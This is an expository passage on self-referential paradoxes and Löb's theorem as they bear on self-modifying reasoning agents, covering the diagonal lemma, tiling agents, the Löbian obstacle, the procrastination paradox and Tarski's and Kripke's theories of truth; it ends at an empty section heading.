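# Self-reference and paradox in logics for self-modifying reasoning agents

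## How self-reference produces the liar, Russell's and Curry's paradoxes

A self-modifying agent is a reasoning system that can rewrite its own program or build a successor. Suppose such an agent makes a change only after it has proved, in some formal logic, that the changed program will behave well. The logic then needs names for programs, sentences and proofs, including the agent's own program. The agent can therefore form sentences about its own sentences, and this allows a group of paradoxes to arise. The oldest is the liar, "This sentence is not true", which is often credited to Eubulides the Megarian, of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). Bertrand Russell found a counterpart about sets, and in 1942 the logician Haskell Curry published one that needs only the word "if". In ordinary logic, each of these paradoxes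 yields a proof of every sentence, so the agent could approve any change to itself.

Some logicians respond to the paradoxes by restricting what a language can express about truth. Others weaken the logic, for instance by counting how often a proof uses a premise, and others replace truth with assertibility or proof with probability. They disagree about how much mathematics each approach preserves and whether any of them lets an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does. These disagreements are hard to understand without the derivations, which are short.

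### How a program or a sentence can refer to itself

It seems at first that no text could contain a full description of itself, since the description would have to be as long as the text and leave room for nothing else. The way round is to store a template together with an instruction to insert the template into itself. This two-line program in the language Python does so:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
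print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of that same text and prints the result, which exactly matches the two lines above. A longer program built the same way could instead check its own text for errors, edit it, or pass it to a theorem prover to reason about the program's behaviour.

Sentences manage it by the same trick. To diagonalise a phrase that contains the letter x is to replace x by a quotation of the whole phrase. Take the phrase "the diagonalisation of x is not true". Its diagonalisation is:

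> The diagonalisation of "the diagonalisation of x is not true" is not true.

Replacing x in the quoted phrase with the phrase's own quotation produces the displayed sentence again. The sentence therefore means that it is itself not true, although it doesn't contain the word "this". IssaRice's *Diagonalization lemma* gives the example with "cannot be proved" instead of "is not true", and that version leads to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

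Arithmetic can do the same with numbers for quotations. Kurt Gödel assigned a code number to every formula, so that claims about formulas become claims about numbers. Putting a numeral into a formula is a purely mechanical operation, and so is the matching operation on the codes; the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* turns on this point. Write ⌜D⌝ for the numeral of D's code. The diagonal lemma then reads: if F is a theory that includes first-order arithmetic (the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers), then for every formula A(x) there is a sentence D such that F proves

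D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

So for every property that the language can express, some sentence is equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself.

Here is the construction with toy numbers. Let Sub(m, n, y) mean "y is the code of the formula that results from putting the numeral n for the variable in formula number m". Given A, form the formula

B(x): there is a y such that A(y) and Sub(x, x, y).

Suppose that the code of B(x) is 17 (real codes are enormous). Let D be B(17), the sentence "there is a y such that A(y) and Sub(17, 17, y)", and suppose that D's code is 402. Substituting 17 for x in B(x) gives B(17), which is D, so 402 is the only y that satisfies Sub(17, 17, y). F can prove this, so D is provably equivalent to A(402). Raatikainen (2015) ends the proof with these steps in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. D contains the numeral 17 and a recipe that leads from 17 to 402,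 but not the numeral 402 itself.

Gödel took this step in 1931 without stating it as a lemma. He focused on the coding, and readers saw only later that they could separate the step from his proof and use it for any property, as *Proof of the Diagonal Lemma in Logic* (2020) recounts. Strictly, D is a statement about numbers and does not refer to any sentence, but the paradoxes need only the equivalence.

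### Sequents, and the rules for handling premises

A sequent is a line of the form Γ ⊢ C, where Γ is a list of premises and C is a conclusion that follows from them. The symbol ⊢ is called the turnstile, and a comma between premises means "together with". If there are no premises, the logic proves C outright. The symbol ⊥ stands for absurdity, a sentence from which every other sentence follows. The order of the premises doesn't matter here, but repetition does, so A, A is a list of two premises.

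Rules that mention no logical word such as "and" or "if" are structural rules. Three of them matter here.

- Weakening: from Γ ⊢ C infer Γ, A ⊢ C. If "it has rained all night" is enough to conclude that the grass is wet, it is still enough after someone adds that today is Tuesday.
- Contraction: from Γ, A, A ⊢ C infer Γ, A ⊢ C. A woman who knows that the shop shuts at six can use the fact to plan her walk and use it again to warn a neighbour, and she has still relied on one fact. Coins behave differently. If a coffee costs two coins, one coin does not buy it.
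- Cut: from Γ ⊢ B and Δ, B ⊢ C infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C. The timetable shows that the last train leaves at eleven; from that, and the length of the walk, it follows that the guests must go by half past ten. So the timetable and the length of the walk settle when the guests must go, and the intermediate conclusion drops out.

There is also identity, A ⊢ A, which hardly anyone questions. Contraction lets a proof use the same assumption more than once. This is so natural for facts that ordinary proofs don't record it, and a mathematician can write "by assumption" twice without keeping count. Sequents show how many times each assumption is used.

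### The liar, line by line

Let Tr be a truth predicate, a predicate that applies to names of sentences. The T-schema, which goes back to Alfred Tarski's work of the 1930s, is the principle

Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A, for every sentence A.

Truth that obeys the schema without exception is called naive truth. It is often easier to split the schema into two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) calls capture (A ⊢ Tr(⌜A⌝)) and release (Tr(⌜A⌝) ⊢ A). Many notions obey only one of these rules. Knowledge obeys release, since whatever someone knows is true, but it does not obey capture. Possibility obeys capture but not release. Truth obeys both rules, and the liar paradox uses both.

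Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "x is not true". The result is a sentence λ such that λ and ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝) follow from each other. With the corner quotes left out for legibility, the derivation runs:

1. Tr(λ) ⊢ ¬Tr(λ). Release leads from Tr(λ) to λ, the construction of λ leads on to ¬Tr(λ), and cut joins the two.
2. Tr(λ), ¬Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. A sentence and its negation together give absurdity.
3. Tr(λ), Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. This is cut: line 1 supplies the premise ¬Tr(λ) of line 2, at the price of a second Tr(λ).
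4. Tr(λ) ⊢ ⊥. Contraction makes the two premises one.
5. ⊢ ¬Tr(λ). What leads to absurdity is not so (negation introduction, or reductio).
6. ⊢ λ. By the construction of λ, and cut.
7. ⊢ Tr(λ). By capture, and cut.
8. ⊢ ⊥. Cut joins line 7 to line 4.

Since everything follows from ⊥, the logic now proves every sentence. The two copies of Tr(λ) in line 3 do different jobs. One serves as the claim that λ is true, and the other serves, by way of release, as the source of the claim that it isn't. Without contraction the argument gets no further than line 3. (Line 4 itself serves twice, in lines 5 and 8, but that is harmless: anyone can repeat the proof of an established result, whereas a premise is something the reasoner has only assumed.)

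The derivation above never assumes that every sentence is either true or not true. Intuitionistic logic, which rejects that principle (the law of excluded middle), accepts all eight lines. The familiar version of the liar does use the principle. It starts from "either λ is true or it is not" and derives a contradiction in both cases, which invites the reply people usually give when they first meet the liar, that the sentence is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also shows that the principle isn't needed, using an argument by reductio, and observes that the version by cases depends on double use too, since each case uses its own assumption twice.

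### Russell's set and Curry's sentence in the same steps

Naive set theory assumes unrestricted comprehension, the principle that for every condition φ(x) there is a set {x : φ(x)} whose members are exactly the things that meet the condition. This makes "u is a member of {x : φ(x)}" equivalent to φ(u), much as the T-schema makes "'A' is true" equivalent to A. Russell's set R is {x : x ∉ x}, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. By comprehension, R ∈ R and ¬(R ∈ R) each imply the other.

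Curry's sentence κ is "if this sentence is true, then B", or Tr(κ) → B, where B can be any sentence, such as "all numbers are prime". The table matches the steps of Russell's and Curry's paradoxes to the numbered lines of the liar argument.

| Line | Rule | Russell's set | Curry's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | comprehension, or release | R ∈ R ⊢ ¬(R ∈ R) | Tr(κ) ⊢ Tr(κ) → B |
| 2 | law for "not", or for "if" | R ∈ R, ¬(R ∈ R) ⊢ ⊥ | Tr(κ), Tr(κ) → B ⊢ B |
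| 3 | cut | R ∈ R, R ∈ R ⊢ ⊥ | Tr(κ), Tr(κ) ⊢ B |
| 4 | contraction | R ∈ R ⊢ ⊥ | Tr(κ) ⊢ B |
| 5 | introduction of "not", or of "if" | ⊢ ¬(R ∈ R) | ⊢ Tr(κ) → B |
| 6–7 | comprehension, or capture | ⊢ R ∈ R | ⊢ Tr(κ) |
| 8 | cut | ⊢ ⊥ | ⊢ B |

The Curry column contains no negation and no absurdity. Line 2 uses modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B), line 5 uses conditional proof (after deriving B from A, assert "if A then B"), and the conclusion is B. Curry's own version concerned properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Peter Geach and Martin Löb gave the version with truth in 1955, and Löb got it from a referee, Leon Henkin, who had noticed it in the proof of what is now Löb's theorem about provability.

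The same entry identifies what the columns share. Let ⊙ be any operator on sentences with two features: if α and ⊙α are both theorems, then so is π, and if ⊙α follows from α, then ⊙α is a theorem. A sentence μ that is interchangeable with ⊙μ then yields a proof of π in five lines. The result is the liar or Russell's paradox when ⊙α means "not α", and Curry's paradox when it means "if α then π". Arthur Prior made this connection in 1955, remarking that Russell's paradox uses only the properties negation shares with implication. The second feature includes contraction, since it combines lines 2 to 5 of the columns into one step.

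This matters for attempts to avoid the paradoxes by changing how "not" works. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, for example, has a value halfway between true and false, which a liar sentence or a simple Curry sentence can take without contradiction. But the paradox returns with the doubled conditional α → (α → π), written α ⇒ π. Suppose π is false and a sentence κ is equivalent to κ ⇒ π. If κ is true, κ ⇒ π is false, and if κ is false or has the middle value, κ ⇒ π is true, so κ cannot consistently take any of the three values. Moh Shaw-Kwei pointed out in 1954 that the paradox returns because the doubled conditional obeys both contraction and modus ponens in this logic.

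Curry-style sets also show how hard it is to separate good instances of comprehension from bad ones. Šujan (2024), in *Set-Theoretic Hypodoxes and co-Russell's Paradox*, considers the set {x : x ∈ x → φ} in classical logic, for any sentence φ. If φ were false, the condition would reduce to x ∉ x and the set would be Russell's, which cannot exist. Asserting that the set exists therefore proves φ. Šujan uses a more elaborate set of this kind to show that almost any set theory that proves at least one instance of comprehension is equivalent to a selection of such instances. The rule "keep whatever instances are consistent" therefore doesn't determine a particular set theory.

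These three paradoxes belong to a wider family of results. In 1969 F. William Lawvere used category theory to describe Cantor's theorem (that a set always has more subsets than members), Russell's paradox and other results in one scheme. *Universal Approach to Selfreferential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* extends a simple form of this scheme to the semantic paradoxes and to fixed points in the theory of computation.

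### Tarski's theorem, and its counterpart for knowledge

Tarski used the liar to prove that any classical theory that includes first-order arithmetic and proves every instance of the T-schema is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝). The T-schema adds λ ↔ Tr(⌜λ⌝), and together they give Tr(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝). So a consistent classical theory of arithmetic cannot define its own truth, because every formula proposed as a definition fails some instance of the schema.

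Tarski's theorem can also be stated in terms of numbers: no formula of arithmetic defines the set of codes of true arithmetical sentences. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness* (Salehi, 2017) derives this and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from a single result. Formulas are ranked by how many times "some number" and "every number" alternate at their head. Σₙ formulas are those of rank n that begin with "some", and Πₙ formulas are those of rank n that begin with "every". The result is that, for each n above 0, no theory that extends the standard axioms of arithmetic, proves only truths and has a Σₙ definition can prove every true Πₙ sentence. The case n = 1 gives Gödel's theorem, because a program can list the theorems of any axiomatic system, and Σ₁ formulas define exactly the sets whose members a program can list. The cases for all n together give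 Tarski's theorem, because a definition of truth would have to have some rank.

Provability therefore differs from truth in a way that matters for agents. Arithmetic can define "provable in F", and an agent can reason about its own proofs in its own language without contradiction. But it can't assume that this predicate satisfies release, and Löb's theorem determines how far that restriction goes.

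An agent that reasons about what is knowable instead of what is true can still run into paradox, as Richard Montague showed in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his theorem for a predicate K, "it is knowable that", with four assumptions: whatever is knowable is so; that principle is itself knowable; the theorems of arithmetic are knowable; and what follows from knowable things is knowable. Take a sentence λ equivalent to ¬K(⌜λ⌝). If λ were knowable, it would hold, and so it would not be knowable. Therefore λ is not knowable, which means that λ holds. But this argument used only knowable premises, so λ is also knowable, which is a contradiction. A designer would want to build each of the four assumptions into a reasoning agent, and they do not include the full capture principle, that whatever is so is knowable.

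### Why an agent cannot ban self-reference, and what it can give up

A ban on self-reference would remove abilities that the agent needs. Forbidding the word "this" would not be enough, because the diagonal lemma doesn't use it. The lemma requires only the ability to describe strings of symbols and substitution in them, or enough arithmetic to imitate both. An agent that reads its own code uses these same abilities, and without them it could not check any program, including its own.

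A filter cannot reliably detect paradoxical sentences from their wording. Charles Parsons gave the example of someone who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realising that he is in room 101. Two speakers can also produce a liar between them if Max asserts that Agnes's claim is true and Agnes asserts that Max's is not. Neither sentence is odd on its own. Stephen Yablo's paradox may involve no circularity at all, though logicians still dispute whether it is self-referential. It uses an infinite series of sentences in which each sentence means that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence were true, all later ones would be untrue, but then the next one would also be true, since everything after it is untrue. So none is true. But then every sentence after the first is untrue, which makes the first one true. A ban on self-reference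 would also exclude many harmless sentences, such as "This sentence contains four words", which is merely false.

If self-reference stays, something else in the eight lines has to go.

- The full T-schema (or, for sets, unrestricted comprehension). Classical logic stays as it is, and release or capture fails for sentences such as λ, so that the proof breaks at line 1 or line 7.
- A logical law. One can deny that a contradiction proves everything, which blocks line 2, or deny that what leads to absurdity is thereby refuted, which blocks line 5. Curry's sentence then demands a matching sacrifice from "if": modus ponens at line 2 or conditional proof at line 5.
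- A structural rule. Without contraction the proof stops at line 3. Those who reject cut find other routes to lines 4 and 7 and refuse to combine them in line 8. A few logicians have looked instead at identity, A ⊢ A, on which line 2 depends.

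## Löb's theorem and the limit on an agent's trust in its successors

An agent could avoid the liar paradox by acting only on what it can prove and never reasoning about truth. But if it considers building a successor that also acts on proofs, it has to infer "this is safe" from "my successor will have proved that this is safe". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system can rarely make that inference.

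### The three derivability conditions

Let T be a formal system in classical logic that includes first-order arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □A for "A is provable in T". The box abbreviates a long arithmetical formula, roughly "some number is the code of a proof whose last line is A". In this section ⊢ A means that T proves A. Logicians use three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

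- D1. If ⊢ A, then ⊢ □A. When T proves something, it also proves that it is provable. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and checking it is a calculation that T can carry out.
- D2. ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Put a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A one after the other, add a step of modus ponens, and the result is a proof of B. T can verify that this always works.
- D3. ⊢ □A → □□A. This is D1 again, but now as a theorem of T: if A has a proof, then it is provable that A has a proof.

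D1 applies only to theorems and is much weaker than the formula A → □A, which would mean that every truth is provable. D3 is that formula with □A in place of A. It holds because, if □A is true, a long enough search will confirm it.

The reflection principle, □A → A, corresponds to release for truth. It is not one of the three conditions, though it looks at least as harmless as they do.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

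Löb's theorem is that T proves A whenever it proves □A → A. For any such sentence A, the proof begins by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then A". This gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".

1. ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). This is the diagonal lemma.
2. ⊢ □(L → (□L → A)). D1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. ⊢ □L → □(□L → A). D2 distributes the box.
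4. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A). D2 distributes it once more.
5. ⊢ □L → □□L. This is D3.
6. ⊢ □L → □A. From lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □L → A. From line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. ⊢ L. From line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. ⊢ □L. D1, applied to line 8.
10. ⊢ A. From lines 7 and 9.

L is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Curry's argument needs release for the sentence κ itself, whereas this one needs only the reflection principle for A, and only at line 7. Everything up to line 6 holds for any A whatever. (Line 6 uses the premise □L twice, so a logic without contraction does not automatically allow it.)

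When A is absurdity, ⊥, the formula □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥. This is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that T proves no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this formula, then T proves ⊥. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, one can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, and this proof may give a better sense of why the theorem is true. Suppose T does not prove A. Then T with ¬A added as an axiom is consistent. If T proved □A → A, the enlarged system would prove ¬□A, "T does not prove A". Since T fails to prove A exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, the enlarged system would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

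### Why the result is surprising

Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsettled, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Any mathematician who trusts the axioms of arithmetic will agree that if those axioms prove the conjecture, then it is true, apparently without committing herself to the conjecture. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself. The conditional is then trivial, since "if P then Q" follows from Q for any P. The same holds for every sentence A, so T proves "if T proves A, then A" exactly when it proves A.

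An agent reasoning in T can accept A once it has a proof of A in T. The problem is that T gives the agent no general guarantee that the conclusions of proofs it has not yet seen are true.

Löb's theorem also answers Leon Henkin's question of whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. The right-to-left half of the equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. By contrast, the T-schema does not settle whether the matching sentence about truth, "This sentence is true", is true or false.

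### An agent that acts only on proofs

In a 2013 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff built a model of a self-modifying agent around Löb's theorem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, describes "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents. Like tiles, the agents repeat a pattern, which includes their goals.

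The agent in the model has a goal and a formal system T, and it performs an act only after finding a proof in T that the act serves the goal. Suppose it runs the gates of a dam and its goal is to keep the town downstream dry. Let Safe(b) mean "act b does not lead to a flood". If the agent finds no proof for any act, it leaves the gates alone, which we assume is safe. Building a successor and handing it the controls is also an act, so it needs a proof.

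A successor is worth building mainly because it will find things that the parent has not found, and a parent that could predict all its acts would hardly need it. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. In the model, the parent may therefore use general facts about the successor, such as the rule in its program, but may not check each of its future acts in turn.

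Let the successor follow the same rule as the parent, with a system T′, and write □′ for provability in T′. The parent's argument for building it would go:

1. For every act b, if the successor does b, then □′Safe(b). The parent can read this off the successor's program, which moves a gate only after it has checked a proof.
2. For every act b, □′Safe(b) → Safe(b). This is the reflection principle for T′, applied to claims of safety.
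3. For every act b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b). From lines 1 and 2.
4. So it is safe to build the successor.

The parent has to prove all four lines in T. Line 1 is no trouble. Now let the successor use the parent's own system, so that T′ is T. If T proves line 2, then by Löb's theorem T proves Safe(b) for every act b, including "open all the gates at the height of the storm". The agent would then approve anything. If T is a sound system, on the other hand, line 2 is unavailable and the argument stops at line 1. The parent can prove that its successor will do only what T proves safe, but it cannot conclude that what the successor does will be safe. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* gives the name "Löbian obstacle" to this inability to form trust by way of proof. (Some critics reply that the model defines trust wrongly.)

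Giving the successor a stronger system T′ doesn't remove this limit. If the agent's system T can prove that T′ proves everything T proves, then the reflection principle for T′ implies the one for T, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

It is tempting to loosen the agent's rule instead. Say that an act passes if it is safe, or if T proves that it passes:

Pass(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □Pass(b)).

This definition passes every act, although it looks like a careful way of accepting proofs about proofs. It yields □Pass(b) → Pass(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves Pass(b) for every b, including the worst possible act. The proof is similar to that of Henkin's sentence and uses no facts about the dam.

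### The designer's argument and the agent's

The obstacle also arises when an agent judges acts by expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, rather than by whether they achieve a goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) formulated this version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback policy, which supplies a default act for every observation, and a "suggester", a clever component that nobody needs to trust. The suggester may propose another act, together with a proof in T that the act's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed act if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default act.

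A designer can see that this arrangement is safe if the theorems of T are true. The agent takes either the default act or an alternative that T has proved to be at least as good, so it never does worse in expectation than the default.

Suppose the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a new agent of the same design. The agent has to show that the act installs the new agent and that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one. Fallenstein and Soares assume that it can do both. It must also show that the new agent will never do worse than the new fallback. It can't repeat the designer's argument for this, because that argument relies on the truth of T's theorems, which the agent can't assume while working inside T. Fallenstein and Soares point out that if T did contain the reflection principle for itself, it would prove that every possible act is at least as good as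 the new fallback, which would make that fallback the worst possible policy.

An agent has trouble even when it evaluates the option of staying unchanged. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat continuing unchanged as a special case of rewriting, in which the machine replaces itself with an identical machine. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine has to prove an upper bound on how well its unchanged self would do. But it cannot prove that its own system is consistent, and an inconsistent machine could accept a proof of anything and might by luck adopt the best policy available. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying unchanged.

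The obstacle can also arise for real agents, which have limited time and memory. For a single sentence A and a fixed limit of k symbols, T can still prove "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A". The proof checks every string up to that length, which either turns up a proof of A or shows that there is none. But this requires the parent to do all the successor's searching in advance. A general argument covering every limit at once would avoid that search, but it runs into the obstacle again. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for provers with bounded resources. Roughly, let A(k) be a series of claims with a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. If T proves the general statement that A(k) is true whenever it has a proof within its limit, then T proves A(k) for all large enough k.

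It is less clear how much this matters for machines that don't run on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model by arguing that logic is the natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system will probably use some form of it whenever it needs very high confidence in a property of its next version. That defense seems fair for systems that need such confidence, but an agent satisfied with good evidence about its successor need not face the obstacle in this form.

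### The descent to weaker systems

Löb's theorem leaves one easy way out, which is to give the successor a weaker system. Take ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ with the reflection principle for T₀ added, so that for every formula φ(n) it has the axiom

for every number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Repeating the construction gives T₂ from T₁, T₃ from T₂, and so on. No system in this series proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that all of them are consistent if ZFC plus the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal is consistent. Such a cardinal is a very large infinite set whose existence mathematicians commonly assume to prove that ZFC is consistent.

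An agent that starts with T₃ can now found a line of three successors.

| Agent | System | Reflection principle it can use | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | T₃ | for T₂ | one that uses T₂ |
| Child | T₂ | for T₁ | one that uses T₁ |
| Grandchild | T₁ | for T₀ | one that uses T₀ |
| Great-grandchild | T₀ | none | none |

The parent does not have to foresee the whole line of successors, because the child will act, including by building the grandchild, only on a proof in T₂ that the act is safe, and the parent trusts those proofs. The great-grandchild has plain ZFC and no reflection principle, so it cannot approve any further agent by this argument, not even a copy of itself. Starting at T₇ allows seven rewrites instead of three. Starting with a system that contains every Tₙ still gives a finite line, because the agent must give its first successor some particular Tₙ.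 If that is the millionth, a million more rewrites are possible.

The successors also become worse at mathematics. The loss shows up even in arithmetic, if the series starts from first-order arithmetic instead of ZFC. A Goodstein sequence begins with a whole number and changes it by a fixed rule. For most starting numbers the values become astronomically large, and yet every such sequence finally comes down to 0. First-order arithmetic can prove this for each starting number separately, but not for all of them in one theorem. The next system up can, because the lower system provably has a proof for each case and the higher one trusts those proofs. A parent with the higher system would thus hand its work to a child that cannot prove something it can prove itself, when the reason for building a successor was presumably to get a better reasoner. (Later repairs number the systems the other way,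 so that each trusts a limited class of claims from the next one up.)

### The agent that puts its task off for ever

Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong if one ignores all this and lets an agent trust its later selves. Their example is an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day. It presses by default, and waits only if it has proved in T that it will still press the button on some later day.

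Write Gₙ for "the agent presses the button on day n or later". On day 1 it may wait if T proves G₂. Here is the proof:

1. If the agent doesn't press on day 2, then □G₃. It waits only when it has such a proof.
2. □G₃ → G₃. This is its trust in its own later reasoning.
3. So on day 2 either the agent presses the button or G₃ holds. In both cases G₂ holds.

The agent therefore waits. On day 2 it proves G₃ by the same three lines and waits again, and on day 3 it proves G₄. It never presses the button. Each morning it has a valid proof, from axioms it accepts, that it will eventually press the button, and each proof has a false conclusion. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who keep putting off a job.

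A system that contains the full reflection principle for itself is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, but the same reasoning works when no system trusts itself. Suppose the agent uses a different system each day, now numbered upwards, with T₁ on day 1, T₂ on day 2 and so on, and each system trusts the next one completely. The three-line argument still works. These systems can all be consistent and still prove something false about the button. T₁ can compute what the agent's program does on any given day, so it proves for each day separately that the agent does not press the button. It also proves that the agent presses it on some day. T₁ is therefore ω-inconsistent, so its theorems cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers, even if none of them contradict each other.

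The trouble arises because the series of days is endless. Suppose instead that day 100 is the last, and that the agent uses the descending systems of the previous section, moving one step lower each day and reaching T₀ on the last. On day 100 it can't prove that it will press later, because no days remain, so it presses. On day 99 it can prove that it will press the next day, so it waits. Everything it proves is then true, though it doesn't press until the last day. Penalizing delay has a similar effect. If the value of pressing halves each day, waiting is worth at most half as much as pressing now, so no sound system will prove that waiting is just as good.

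The paradox needs both an unlimited future and a goal that is indifferent to delay, and few real tasks have both. A machine may be unlikely to fail in just this way, but the example is still a useful test of the reasoning. Each of the three lines seems like one a sensible agent should accept, yet a person told about the situation sees at once that the agent has to press the button on some actual day.

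An agent that uses plain ZFC passes the test. It lacks line 2, so it cannot prove that waiting is all right, and it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". The obstacle stops an agent from approving a harmless rewrite, but it also stops the agent from putting off the button press in the expectation that a later version will do it, when none will.

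Agents may be able to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Löb's theorem held up the study of tiling for agents that must prove things about their actions, and Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that agents who reason probabilistically do not face this obstacle. However, Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Fallenstein and Soares also report that an early system by Paul Christiano and others, which used probabilities to avoid the obstacle, falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

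A remedy therefore has to meet two demands:

- Trust in an equal successor. The agent must be able to approve a successor whose system is at least as strong as its own, and the successor must be able to do the same, without the line ever running out.
- No endless delay. The agent must not be able to justify putting off a task merely because each later version will have proved that a still later one will do it.

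The descending systems do not meet the demand for equal trust, and the full reflection principle allows endless delay. Both demands are hard to meet together because the agent's trust in its successor makes the delay look justified.

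## Restricting truth and trust by levels

Each of the descending systems can establish the trustworthiness only of systems below it, a pattern that follows Tarski's restriction on truth. Using levels leaves intact the classical logic that mathematics depends on, as would the proof checker that an agent runs on its own code. The liar paradox needs a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing that same predicate. Limiting this one predicate seems less disruptive than revising the rules behind every proof.

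### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

The hierarchy starts with a language L₀ that can describe numbers and its own sentences but has no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate Tr₁, which applies to the true sentences of L₀. L₂ adds Tr₂ for the true sentences of L₁, and so on. The T-schema holds for Tr₁ as long as it is applied to a sentence of L₀.

The diagonal lemma still works in L₁ and gives a sentence λ₁ equivalent to ¬Tr₁(⌜λ₁⌝). But λ₁ contains Tr₁, so it isn't a sentence of L₀ and Tr₁ doesn't apply to it. This makes λ₁ true, which L₂ can express as Tr₂(⌜λ₁⌝). That doesn't contradict ¬Tr₁(⌜λ₁⌝), because Tr₁ and Tr₂ are different predicates.

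Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that people don't use the word "true" with fixed levels. His examples come from Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Suppose Nixon's former counsel, John Dean, asserts that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false. Dean would have to pick a level higher than that of anything Nixon said about Watergate, and he has no way of knowing how high that is. Now suppose Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means to include the other's remark, but with fixed levels at most one of them can. Yet the facts may settle whether each remark is true. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false, and if everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's remark is true. Two agents that audit each other's reports would have the same difficulty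 with fixed levels.

### Kripke's fixed point in stages

Kripke's alternative has a single truth predicate and does not assign levels to sentences in advance. At first, the predicate is undefined for everything. At each stage, every sentence that has come out true goes on a list of truths, and every one that has come out false goes on a list of falsehoods. The predicate then applies to the sentences on the first list and fails to apply to those on the second. A sentence's level is the stage at which it first goes on a list.

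Sentences in neither list have no value, so the construction needs rules for evaluating compound sentences that contain them. The usual choice is the strong Kleene scheme. "Not A" has the opposite value to A, and no value if A has none. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise without a value. "If A then B" means "not A, or B".

Here are five sentences:

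- A: 2 + 2 = 4.
- B: A is not true.
- C: B is not true, or D is true.
- D: D is not true. (the liar)
- E: E is true. (sometimes called the truth-teller)

| Stage | Listed as true | Listed as false | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | true | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | A | none | true | false | – | – | – |
| 2 | A | B | true | false | true | – | – |
| 3 | A, C | B | true | false | true | – | – |

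A gets its value first because it doesn't mention truth. B gets its value once A has one, and C once B has one. C is true even though half of it concerns the liar, because an "or" sentence needs only one true part. No values change at stage 3 or later, so the process has reached a fixed point, where every sentence X has the same value as "X is true". Kripke calls A, B and C grounded, meaning that the search for their values ends in sentences that don't mention truth. For D and E the search goes in a circle.

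D and E differ, however. If someone adds E by hand to either the truths or the falsehoods, it comes out with that value and stays there. There are therefore several fixed points, and the table shows the smallest. The liar has no value in any of them, because assigning it either value makes it come out with the other.

A full language has infinitely many sentences, so the process has to continue past every finite stage. It still ends, because a sentence keeps its value once it has one, and eventually no more sentences can gain one.

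### The missing conditional

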